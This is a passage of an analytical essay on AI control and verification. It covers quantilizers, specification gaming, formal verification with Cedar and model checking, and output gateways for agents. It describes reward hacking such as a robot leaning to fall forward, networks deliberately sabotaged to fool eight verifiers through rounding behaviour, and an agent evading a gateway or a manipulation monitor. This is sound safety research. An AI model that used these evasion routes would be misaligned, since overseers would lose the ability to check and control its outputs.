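They would also have struggled to write a good objective. If they had scored drawings by how sensible they looked, the river-water plan would have beaten the air conditioner. If they had built each device and scored it by the temperature in the house, the air conditioner would have done well, but so would a device that poured cold water over the thermometer. Marklund and colleagues describe the same choice for modern designers. Scoring outcomes lets a designer reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find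 one, but it also rewards methods the designer would have rejected.

### Easy to list, hard to use

In an exchange on an online forum, one commenter argued that search algorithms work only in simple spaces, such as the possible positions in chess, and that for philosophy or literature even defining the space would be very hard. A second commenter objected that the space of neural networks, which the first had also given as an example, isn't simple, because such networks can in principle carry out any computation. The first replied that programs in a minimal programming language can do the same and are still trivial to list, and that the difficulty is in marking out the useful ones. The second answered that nobody has to do this in advance. The space should be general enough to contain every solution, and for abstract subjects the harder problem is choosing an objective that picks out the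 good ones. The first then accepted that the space is defined, but replied that the easiest definitions to give are also the least helpful. For example, the list includes a program that gives the best possible diagnosis for any set of symptoms, but a doctor would still have to find it.

The two sides had nearly agreed. A designer can define a very general space in one line, but then has to put everything that distinguishes a good diagnosis from a bad one into the objective or the search method. A narrower space would contain some of that information, but only because someone had already worked out what to exclude.

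The American philosopher W. V. Quine made a related point in a short piece called "Universal Library". Like the library in Borges's story, Quine's has every possible book of a fixed length, which he sets at 500,000 characters in an alphabet of about eighty. It therefore contains every truth that anyone can put into words, spread over several volumes where necessary. It also contains every falsehood, and a reader has no way of knowing which volume to take down.

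Quine then makes the library smaller. Two symbols can replace the eighty, as in Morse code, and short strips can replace the books, since readers can put strips together. With 17 symbols to a strip, there are only 131,072 strips. *The Artifice of Babel* remarks that producing *Hamlet* by combining these strips at random is as easy as finding a readable copy in the full library. Quine ends with a library of two volumes, one containing a dot and the other a dash, from which a reader can still spell out every truth.

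The library gives its readers no information because choosing a book from it takes as much information as writing the book. There are 80<sup>500,000</sup> volumes, so a catalogue that numbered them in the same eighty characters would need numbers up to 500,000 characters long, as long as the books themselves. Similarly, a language model's set of possible outputs contains an excellent answer to almost any question, but a designer who knows only that the set contains the answer knows very little about what the answer is.

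### Quantilizers

If a full search is dangerous because the score might be wrong somewhere, the agent can search less thoroughly. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in a finite version of their model, an agent with sufficiently limited capabilities can do better than one with no information, even if its score is far from perfect. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had already proposed an exact rule for doing this. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes an agent called a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of a base distribution instead of taking the single best output. The base distribution gives every output a probability, such as the chance that a person would choose it.

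We can derive a limit on the harm a quantilizer does. Let B(a) be the probability of output a in the base distribution, and let h(a) ≥ 0 be the harm that output a does.

1. Rank the outputs by score, and keep the best ones until their base probabilities add up to q. If the last one would take the total over q, keep only part of its probability.
2. Choose among the outputs that remain in proportion to the probabilities kept. These add up to q, so dividing by q turns them into proper probabilities.
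3. Each output now has a probability of at most B(a)/q.
4. Multiply by h(a) and add up over all outputs. The expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm of the base distribution.

If q is 0.1, the expected harm is at most ten times that of the base, and if q is 0.01, at most a hundred times. The designer doesn't need to know which outputs are harmful. In the example with 1,001,000 outputs, suppose the base gives them all the same probability. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses among the best 10,010, so it selects the harmful output about once in 10,000 attempts, while a full search selects it every time.

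The example with three outputs shows how the choice of q matters.

| q | Chance of the worst output | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the base itself) | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 0.70 |
| 0.02 or less | 100% | 0.40 |

At q = 0.5, the quantilizer never selects the mediocre second output and rarely selects the third. As q gets smaller, it becomes a maximiser and selects the overrated output more often.

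Carey (2019) shows in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the guarantee depends on the score missing only harms. If it can also miss benefits, these may offset the harms in the average, so a safe average doesn't rule out large risks. Suppose half the outputs in the base bring an unscored benefit of 100 and the other half an unscored harm of 100. The average harm is zero, but if the harmful half scores higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 always does 100 points of harm. Step 4 fails here because it requires h(a) never to be negative.

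MIRI adds that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If the robot chooses ten commands one at a time with q = 0.5, each choice can double the probability of a command, so a harmful sequence can become 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 times as likely as in the base distribution. For 1,000 tokens, the factor can be about 10<sup>301</sup>. If the robot applies the rule once to complete sequences, the factor is at most 2. A definite set of complete sequences is useful because the designer can apply the rule to it.

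Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, using human play as the base. In one, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but its score measured how far it leaned, and an agent trained to maximise the score leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers did better than maximisers in all three tasks. One quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of the human players in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The results support the claim that maximising a poor score is harmful, but they give only limited evidence that quantilizing is better than copying people.

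### Where does the base distribution come from?

The set of outputs doesn't determine which base distribution to use. Giving every output the same probability requires no further information, but almost all strings are gibberish. Suppose, generously, that 1,000 of a language model's 200,000 tokens would make sense at each point in a text. About one in 10<sup>53</sup> strings of 23 tokens would then make sense throughout. The best 1% of strings would still be nearly all gibberish, so the designer would need a q of about 10<sup>−53</sup> or less. The limit on expected harm would then be about 10<sup>53</sup> times the base's expected harm, or more. This could be acceptable only if the base's expected harm were even smaller than q, and nobody could measure anything so small by looking at random strings.

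Huang and colleagues prove a general limit that leads to the same conclusion. If an ideal answer has probability 1/C in the base and the score's average squared error is e, then in some cases every method falls short of the ideal by at least √(C × e)/4. With C = 10,000 and e = 0.0001, the shortfall is 0.25. If all strings of 23 tokens were equally likely, C would be about 10<sup>122</sup>, and e would have to be below 10<sup>−122</sup> to rule out a shortfall that large.

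A base distribution taken from people is much more useful. If people steer the kitchen robot with a joystick and get the dishes clean half the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 could succeed every time, with no more than four times the expected harm of the people steering. For language models, *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests training a model on human text and asking it to describe how a good person would do a task, but it questions how much this would help. The simplest way to build a quantilizer is to draw about 1/q samples and keep the best, so getting an answer as good as the best in a million takes about a million samples. Such an answer is also further from what people normally do, which was the basis for expecting it to be safe.

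An imitation of people may also be less safe than the people themselves. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that maximise a score under a penalty for departing from a learned model of trusted humans. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful model can't rule out actions that the humans would never take, so it gives them some probability. A strong agent can exploit this. For example, suppose no person would put a blanket on the heater, but the model gives that action a probability of one in 10,000. If the action has the highest score, a quantilizer with q = 0.0001 will choose it every time.

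Cohen and colleagues trained a language model under such a penalty and found signs of the predicted behaviour, which they describe as bad but not catastrophic. They propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but they have no practical way to test one yet. *Quantilization*, a page on the online forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build. In every version, the assurance of safety comes from what designers know about people, and the list of outputs only supplies the items to which they assign probabilities.

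### Small games and short menus

A definite domain is enough when the designer can check the score of every member and nothing outside the score matters. Tic-tac-toe on paper meets both conditions. So does the robot's four-item menu, if each routine has the same effects every time and the designer knows them. The system that can answer only yes or no does not meet them, because the effects of its two outputs depend on soup, guests and neighbours. Yudkowsky would assume at least a one-in-three probability that a superintelligence is cognitively uncontainable, unless it has no options more complicated than reporting what ZF set theory can prove.

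A much larger set can also be safe to search if the score is correct by construction. Suppose a program must factorise a 600-digit number, and the designer allows it to output only two numbers, each greater than 1 and at most 600 digits long. There are about 10<sup>1,200</sup> such pairs. A pair scores 1 if its product is the right number and 0 otherwise, so multiplication gives the correct score for any pair, including those nobody will ever look at. A full search can't find an overrated output because there are none. But the score covers only the arithmetic, and if the number protects someone's bank account, the correct factors could be the most harmful output in the set.

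## Does such a set help a verifier prove that every action is safe?

An objective has to rank the outputs, but a verifier only has to show that all of them meet a condition, such as being safe. It seems certain that in any set of outputs, either every output is safe or some output is not. Dummett and the American logician Solomon Feferman held that even this depends on having a definite domain.

### What a definite domain adds to logic

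Classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, includes the law of excluded middle, which says that for any statement, either it or its negation is true. Intuitionistic logic does without this law. In *Definite totalities and determinate truth in conceptual structuralism*, Fischer and Zicchetti (2024) examine Feferman's slogan that "what's definite is the domain of classical logic", while intuitionistic logic suits everything else. In their account, as in Crosilla and Linnebo's, a definite predicate either applies or fails to apply to each member of the domain. A domain is definite if, for any definite predicate, "every member satisfies it" is either true or false, and so is "some member satisfies it". This test is close to Weyl's.

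If "safe" is a definite predicate and the outputs are a definite domain, the rest follows in three steps.

1. "Unsafe" is a definite predicate too, so "some output is unsafe" is either true or false.
2. If it is true, some output is not safe.
3. If it is false, no output is unsafe. Each output is either safe or unsafe, so every output is safe.

This reasoning can fail when the domain can still grow. Every output so far might be safe, but an unsafe one could appear later. It would then be wrong to call "some output is unsafe" true now, but too early to call it false, so the first step fails.

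To work out how much follows from definiteness in arithmetic, Fischer and Zicchetti start with an intuitionistic theory that proves "A or B" only if it proves A or proves B. When they add the assumption that quantifying over the natural numbers preserves definiteness, they get all of classical arithmetic. When they add only the half of the assumption that concerns "every", the new theory proves "this theory is consistent or it is not", but by Gödel's theorem it proves neither alternative. Similarly, definiteness justifies a verifier in asserting "every output is safe or some output is not", but it does not show which alternative is true.

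This doesn't show that the natural numbers are a definite domain. Feferman thought they were because mathematicians find the number sequence clear and agree about arithmetic, but Fischer and Zicchetti say that assessing this reason would probably take an empirical study. We don't need such an argument for a finite set of outputs, because intuitionists also accept the three steps for any finite list whose items we could check.

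On the opposing view, classical logic needs no such justification for any domain. In *Generality explained*, Linnebo (2021) describes definite domains as "classical islands in an intuitionistic ocean" and notes that some theorists treat every domain as definite, because they accept that for any condition there are some things which are all and only the things that meet it.

Potter, in *Classical arithmetic is part of intuitionistic arithmetic*, also casts doubt on Dummett's argument, using a translation that Gödel gave in 1933. The translation reads "some output is unsafe" as "not every output is safe", and "A or B" as "A and B are not both false". The disputed statement, "every output is safe or some output is unsafe", then means only that "every output is safe" and "not every output is safe" are not both false, which an intuitionist accepts. Potter shows that all of classical arithmetic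 can be translated in this way, and suggests that it is hard to find a neutral standpoint for choosing between the two views. But the translated statement is less useful to a verifier, because "some output is unsafe" no longer implies that anyone could find the unsafe output.

The dispute over which logic is right matters less for a fixed, finite set of outputs. Linnebo proves that once a domain is circumscribed, classical reasoning about "every member" can fail only because of the predicate. But the predicate "safe" contains quantifiers over situations and later times, and listing the outputs doesn't make those definite. Whichever logic is right, the verifier still has to find out whether any output is unsafe.

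### A million outputs that pass

Suppose a verifier tests a million outputs, drawn uniformly at random from the strings of 23 tokens, and all of them pass. If a share p of all strings would fail, the chance of a million passes is (1 − p)<sup>1,000,000</sup>, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.000003. The verifier can say with 95% confidence that no more than about three strings in a million would fail. But there are about 8 × 10<sup>121</sup> strings, so as many as 2.5 × 10<sup>116</sup> of them could still be unsafe.

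More tests hardly change this. Running ten times as many tests lowers the limit by a factor of ten, so even if a trillion tests passed, up to 2.5 × 10<sup>110</sup> strings could still be unsafe.

The sample is also a poor guide to what the system will write. If one string in 10<sup>53</sup> makes sense, as assumed earlier, the chance that the million sampled strings contain a single readable sentence is about one in 10<sup>47</sup>, so the verifier has almost certainly tested only gibberish. Sampling messages that the system itself produces is much more informative, but a limit of three harmful messages in a million still allows 30 a day from a system that sends ten million. The limit also holds only while the system is used as it was in the test. A system that searches for the highest score doesn't draw at random, and neither does a user who tries thousands of prompts to get past its safeguards.

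Engineers faced this problem long ago. Clarke, McMillan and colleagues write in *Symbolic Model Checking* that simulation is the most widely used way to verify computing systems. But they say that simulating everything takes too many resources, and that simulating only part can miss important events.

### Thirty-four robots and 10<sup>20</sup> states

A proof can cover many cases at once. Suppose a restaurant has 34 kitchen robots, and two bits describe whether each robot's arm is raised and whether its gripper is open. Together they have 4<sup>34</sup> possible states, about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup>, which is too many to check one by one. A state is dangerous if any robot has its arm raised and its gripper open, because that robot will drop whatever it is holding.

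In *Symbolic Model Checking: 10<sup>20</sup> States and Beyond*, Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992) represent a whole set of states with a formula instead of a list. They store the formula as a binary decision diagram, which is a chart of yes-or-no questions. In the chart for the dangerous states, the first question is whether the first robot's arm is raised. If it is, the next question is whether that robot's gripper is open, and if so, the state is dangerous. A "no" to either question leads to the same two questions about the next robot. If no robot has both a raised arm and an open gripper, the state is not dangerous. The chart has only 68 questions, but it sorts all 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> states correctly.

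Now suppose each robot can raise its arm only while its gripper is closed, and can open its gripper only while its arm is down. At each step, every robot makes one move or stays as it is. The verifier works out which states the robots can reach.

1. It starts with the single state in which all arms are down and all grippers are closed.
2. It adds every state that the robots can reach in one step. Each robot can now be down and closed, raised and closed, or down and open, so the set contains 3<sup>34</sup> states, about 1.7 × 10<sup>16</sup>.
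3. It repeats this for a second step, which adds nothing, so the set is complete.
4. It compares the set with the dangerous states and finds that they have no member in common.

The verifier works directly on the charts, so it never lists the 1.7 × 10<sup>16</sup> states. The chart for these states is the chart for the dangerous states with the final answers swapped. As in the busy beaver proof, a system that can't leave a set stays in it however long it runs.

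Burch and colleagues report that their method can verify models with more than 10<sup>20</sup> states, while published methods that listed the states had reached at most 10<sup>8</sup>. They add that it doesn't prevent an explosion in every case, and that the order of the questions is critical. If our chart put the questions about all 34 arms before any about the grippers, it would need a separate branch for every combination of raised arms and grow to about 34 billion questions. The chart can be short because the danger depends on one robot at a time. For a set of states with no such pattern, a chart may be no better than a list.

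### Every request that anyone could make

The robots have finitely many states, but proofs of this kind can also cover a domain with no upper limit. Cedar is a programming language that Amazon's cloud-computing business uses on a large scale to write access policies, the rules about who may do what in a computer system. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) explains how to prove statements about every request a policy might receive. A request consists of who is asking, what they want to do and to what, and circumstances such as the time. A name can be any string, and there can be any number of users, groups and files, so nobody could finish checking the requests one by one.

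Suppose an email agent may write only to addresses on its owner's list. A developer then adds a rule that lets it reply to anyone in a conversation that a listed person started. The verifier needs to find out whether the agent can now write to someone who isn't on the list.

1. A compiler turns the policy into a formula, with variables for the recipient, the conversation and the other parts of a request.
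2. The verifier adds the condition that the recipient is not on the list.
3. A solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true, searches for a request that meets both conditions.
4. Here it finds one, in which a listed person has copied a stranger into a conversation and the agent replies to the stranger.

If the developer removes the new rule, the solver can prove that no values make the formula true. The proof covers every possible recipient, including people who don't have an email address yet.

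In one of Cutler and colleagues' examples, a developer rewrites the rules of a to-do list application. The solver finds that an intern called Aaron could see which lists he owned under the old rules but not under the new ones. The analyses in their experiments took 75.1 milliseconds on average. The analyses are reliable because Cutler and colleagues limited what a policy can express. Cedar has no general loops, for instance, and its designers chose its features so that a program can always find the answer to the solver's question. A policy language that could describe any Turing machine would have the same problems as the 215-state machine.

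Someone still has to decide what "every request" covers. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) points out that the schema, which declares the types of user, action and object that exist, determines which requests such a claim covers. In the paper's example, a musician wants to let band members download the tracks of a new album. If the schema records only that a user has the role "band member", members of any band can download them. No later check can reveal the mistake, because the schema cannot express which band someone belongs to.

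In their system, a language model proposes the schema and the policy, and a reviewer (a person or another model) approves the schema and the meaning of each requirement in small pieces. They tested it on 316 requests derived from documents about healthcare, education and conference management. The schema could express 270 of these, and the policy decided 268 of the 270 correctly. When the same model wrote everything directly, its schema could express 253 and its policy decided only 109 correctly. But a proof about every request that the reviewed schema can express still doesn't cover the 46 that it can't.

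Someone who finds such a gap can extend the schema. The domain then grows, much as supporters of indefinite extensibility would expect, and the old proof no longer covers all of it. But when an automatic proof takes a fraction of a second, the verifier can rerun it on the extended schema.

### Students and whales

Linnebo's paper helps explain why some proofs hold up when a domain grows. Linnebo compares "every student of mine is born on a Monday" with "every whale is a mammal". If the statement about students is true, it is true because each individual student was born on a Monday and there are no others. The statement about whales is true because being a mammal is part of what it is to be a whale, and the explanation needn't mention any particular whale. Linnebo calls the explanation for the students instance-based and the one for the whales generic. Some statements have both kinds of explanation,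 and others need a mixture of the two.

An instance-based explanation includes the fact that the list of instances is complete, so it may fail when another student enrols. The generic explanation for the whales still works when another whale is born. Linnebo concludes that a statement about everything in a domain can be true even if the domain has no definite range of members, as long as the explanation is at least partly generic.

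The proof about the restaurant's robots can be generic too. The rules of movement prevent any robot of that design from having its arm raised and its gripper open at the same time, so the restaurant could buy a thousand more without a new proof. Linnebo considers the view that the future is open, meaning that it isn't yet settled which objects will exist. Someone who holds this view will deny that "all robots of this design" has a definite domain, but can still accept the proof.

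However, Linnebo is asking what makes a general statement true, not how anyone could know it. Each of the 8 × 10<sup>121</sup> strings might be harmless for a different reason. "Every output is safe" would then be true and have an instance-based explanation, but no verifier could work through it. With a set of this size, a verifier needs reasons that cover many outputs at once, whether or not the set is definite.

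### A finite domain that is harder to check

Replacing an infinite domain with a finite one can make a verifier's task harder. This happens in research on neural networks, where a common aim is to prove that small changes to an image never change the label a network gives it. In the mathematical description of the network, each pixel's brightness is a real number, so infinitely many images are close to any given one. A verifier can handle them in groups by carrying intervals of values through each layer of the network. For example, if a pixel's value x lies between 0.2 and 0.3, then 2x + 1 lies between 1.4 and 1.6.

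Computers normally use floating-point numbers instead of real numbers. These have a limited number of digits, so the computer rounds the result of each step. This leaves only finitely many possible images and outputs. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that guarantees about the real-number version of a network may not hold for the version that runs on a computer. One reason is that, with rounding, the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It rounds 1,000 + 1 to 1,000, and subtracting 1,000 then gives 0. If it calculates 1,000 − 1,000 first and then adds 1, it gets 1.

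There are three ways to add three numbers in pairs, and 34,459,425 ways to add ten. The one a computer uses can depend on the processor, the software and how many images it handles at once.

Szász and colleagues used this to build networks that could make a verifier give a wrong answer. They took a network that recognises handwritten digits and hid a small sum in it whose value depends on the precision or the order of the arithmetic. When the sum takes the wrong value, the network mislabels digits. One of these networks was right 98.11% of the time in 64-bit arithmetic but only 0.11% of the time in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running on a graphics processor, was right 0.11% of the time when it handled images one by one and 98.11% in batches of ten.

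They then gave four types of sabotaged network to eight leading verifiers. All eight caught the easiest type, but none caught the type that responds to precision or the hardest of the three types that respond to order. That last type could misbehave in principle, but never did in the eight computing environments the researchers tried. The results show that a proof about real numbers can be correct and still fail to guarantee what a deployed network will do. Since the researchers designed these networks to mislead, the results don't show that ordinary networks behave very differently after rounding.

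The real numbers are easier to handle because they obey simple laws. The order of addition doesn't change a sum, so one calculation covers every order. With rounding, the order can change the result, so a verifier would have to find the order that gives the lowest or highest one. Szász and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that this problem is NP-hard, which would mean there is probably no fast method that works in every case. The proof is therefore easier for the real numbers, whose concept Dummett considered indefinitely extensible, than for the floating-point numbers of a given format, which are a definite totality by anyone's standard.

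Making the calculation more predictable would solve the problem, but using a smaller set of numbers wouldn't. If the computer always adds in the same known order, a verifier that uses the same order and rounding can get a guarantee for the deployed network. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which can keep rounding error within a known limit.

### Two rules for an email agent

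Suppose an email agent can only output an address and a text, each with a maximum length. Its possible outputs form a finite set. The owner wants every output in that set to follow two rules: it must go to a listed address, and it must not persuade a reader to do harm.

The rule about addresses depends on one part of each output. A gateway, a program between the agent and the mail server, can compare the address with the list and block the message if there is no match. The proof needs only two premises:

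1. Every message from the agent goes through the gateway.
2. The gateway forwards a message only if its address is on the list.

The proof holds whatever the text contains. The agent could write in a new language, or use a concept that nobody has thought of yet, and the address would still be on the list. Developers already use gateways like this for AI agents. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes a service that intercepts every request agents send through its gateways and checks it against Cedar policies before allowing access to a tool.

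The rule about persuasion is different because an output's effect depends on things outside it, as with the kitchen robot's "yes". "The spare key is under the blue pot" is useful to a house-sitter, but it could persuade a burglar to try the front door. No program can detect harm in every case, and human conversation is a rich domain, so a capable agent may persuade people in ways the verifier never considered.

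The owner could train a second model to score messages for manipulation and have the gateway block every message that scores above 0.1. This rule is a condition on outputs, and the gateway can enforce it. But it is not the rule the owner wanted, and an agent that searches for persuasive messages is likely to find manipulative ones that score too low to be blocked.

A definite domain is therefore not sufficient for verification, since both rules have the same domain and the verifier can prove only one of them. It isn't necessary either, because the proof about the robots' grippers holds even if nothing settles how many robots there will be. The verifier needs a condition that it can state in terms of the outputs and that has a structure letting one argument cover many outputs. The sabotaged networks show that stating the condition isn't enough. "Gives the same label to every nearby image"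 is a precise condition on a network's outputs, but rounding removes much of the regularity that makes it possible to prove.

The best argument for the fixed channel is that nobody could prove the rule about addresses without one. The proof assumes that every message goes through the gateway, which is a practical version of the output reply's main claim that everything the system does leaves through a known interface. If the agent also had a web browser that bypassed the gateway, it could obey the rule in every message it sends through the gateway and still write to a stranger through a webmail page, so the proof would fail. The proof needs a single route and a known message format, but it doesn't need a limit on message length, so it would work even if the set of possible messages were infinite.

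The designer can also restrict a known channel. If the agent can only choose one of 20 approved messages and fill in a date, a person can read all 20 and consider how the people on the list are likely to react. This restriction makes the agent much less useful, and it doesn't remove every risk, since even a plain "yes" was dangerous to a guest with a peanut allergy. But the owner can judge the risk of 20 familiar messages much better than the risk of every text the agent could write, as long as the agent can't send messages any other way.
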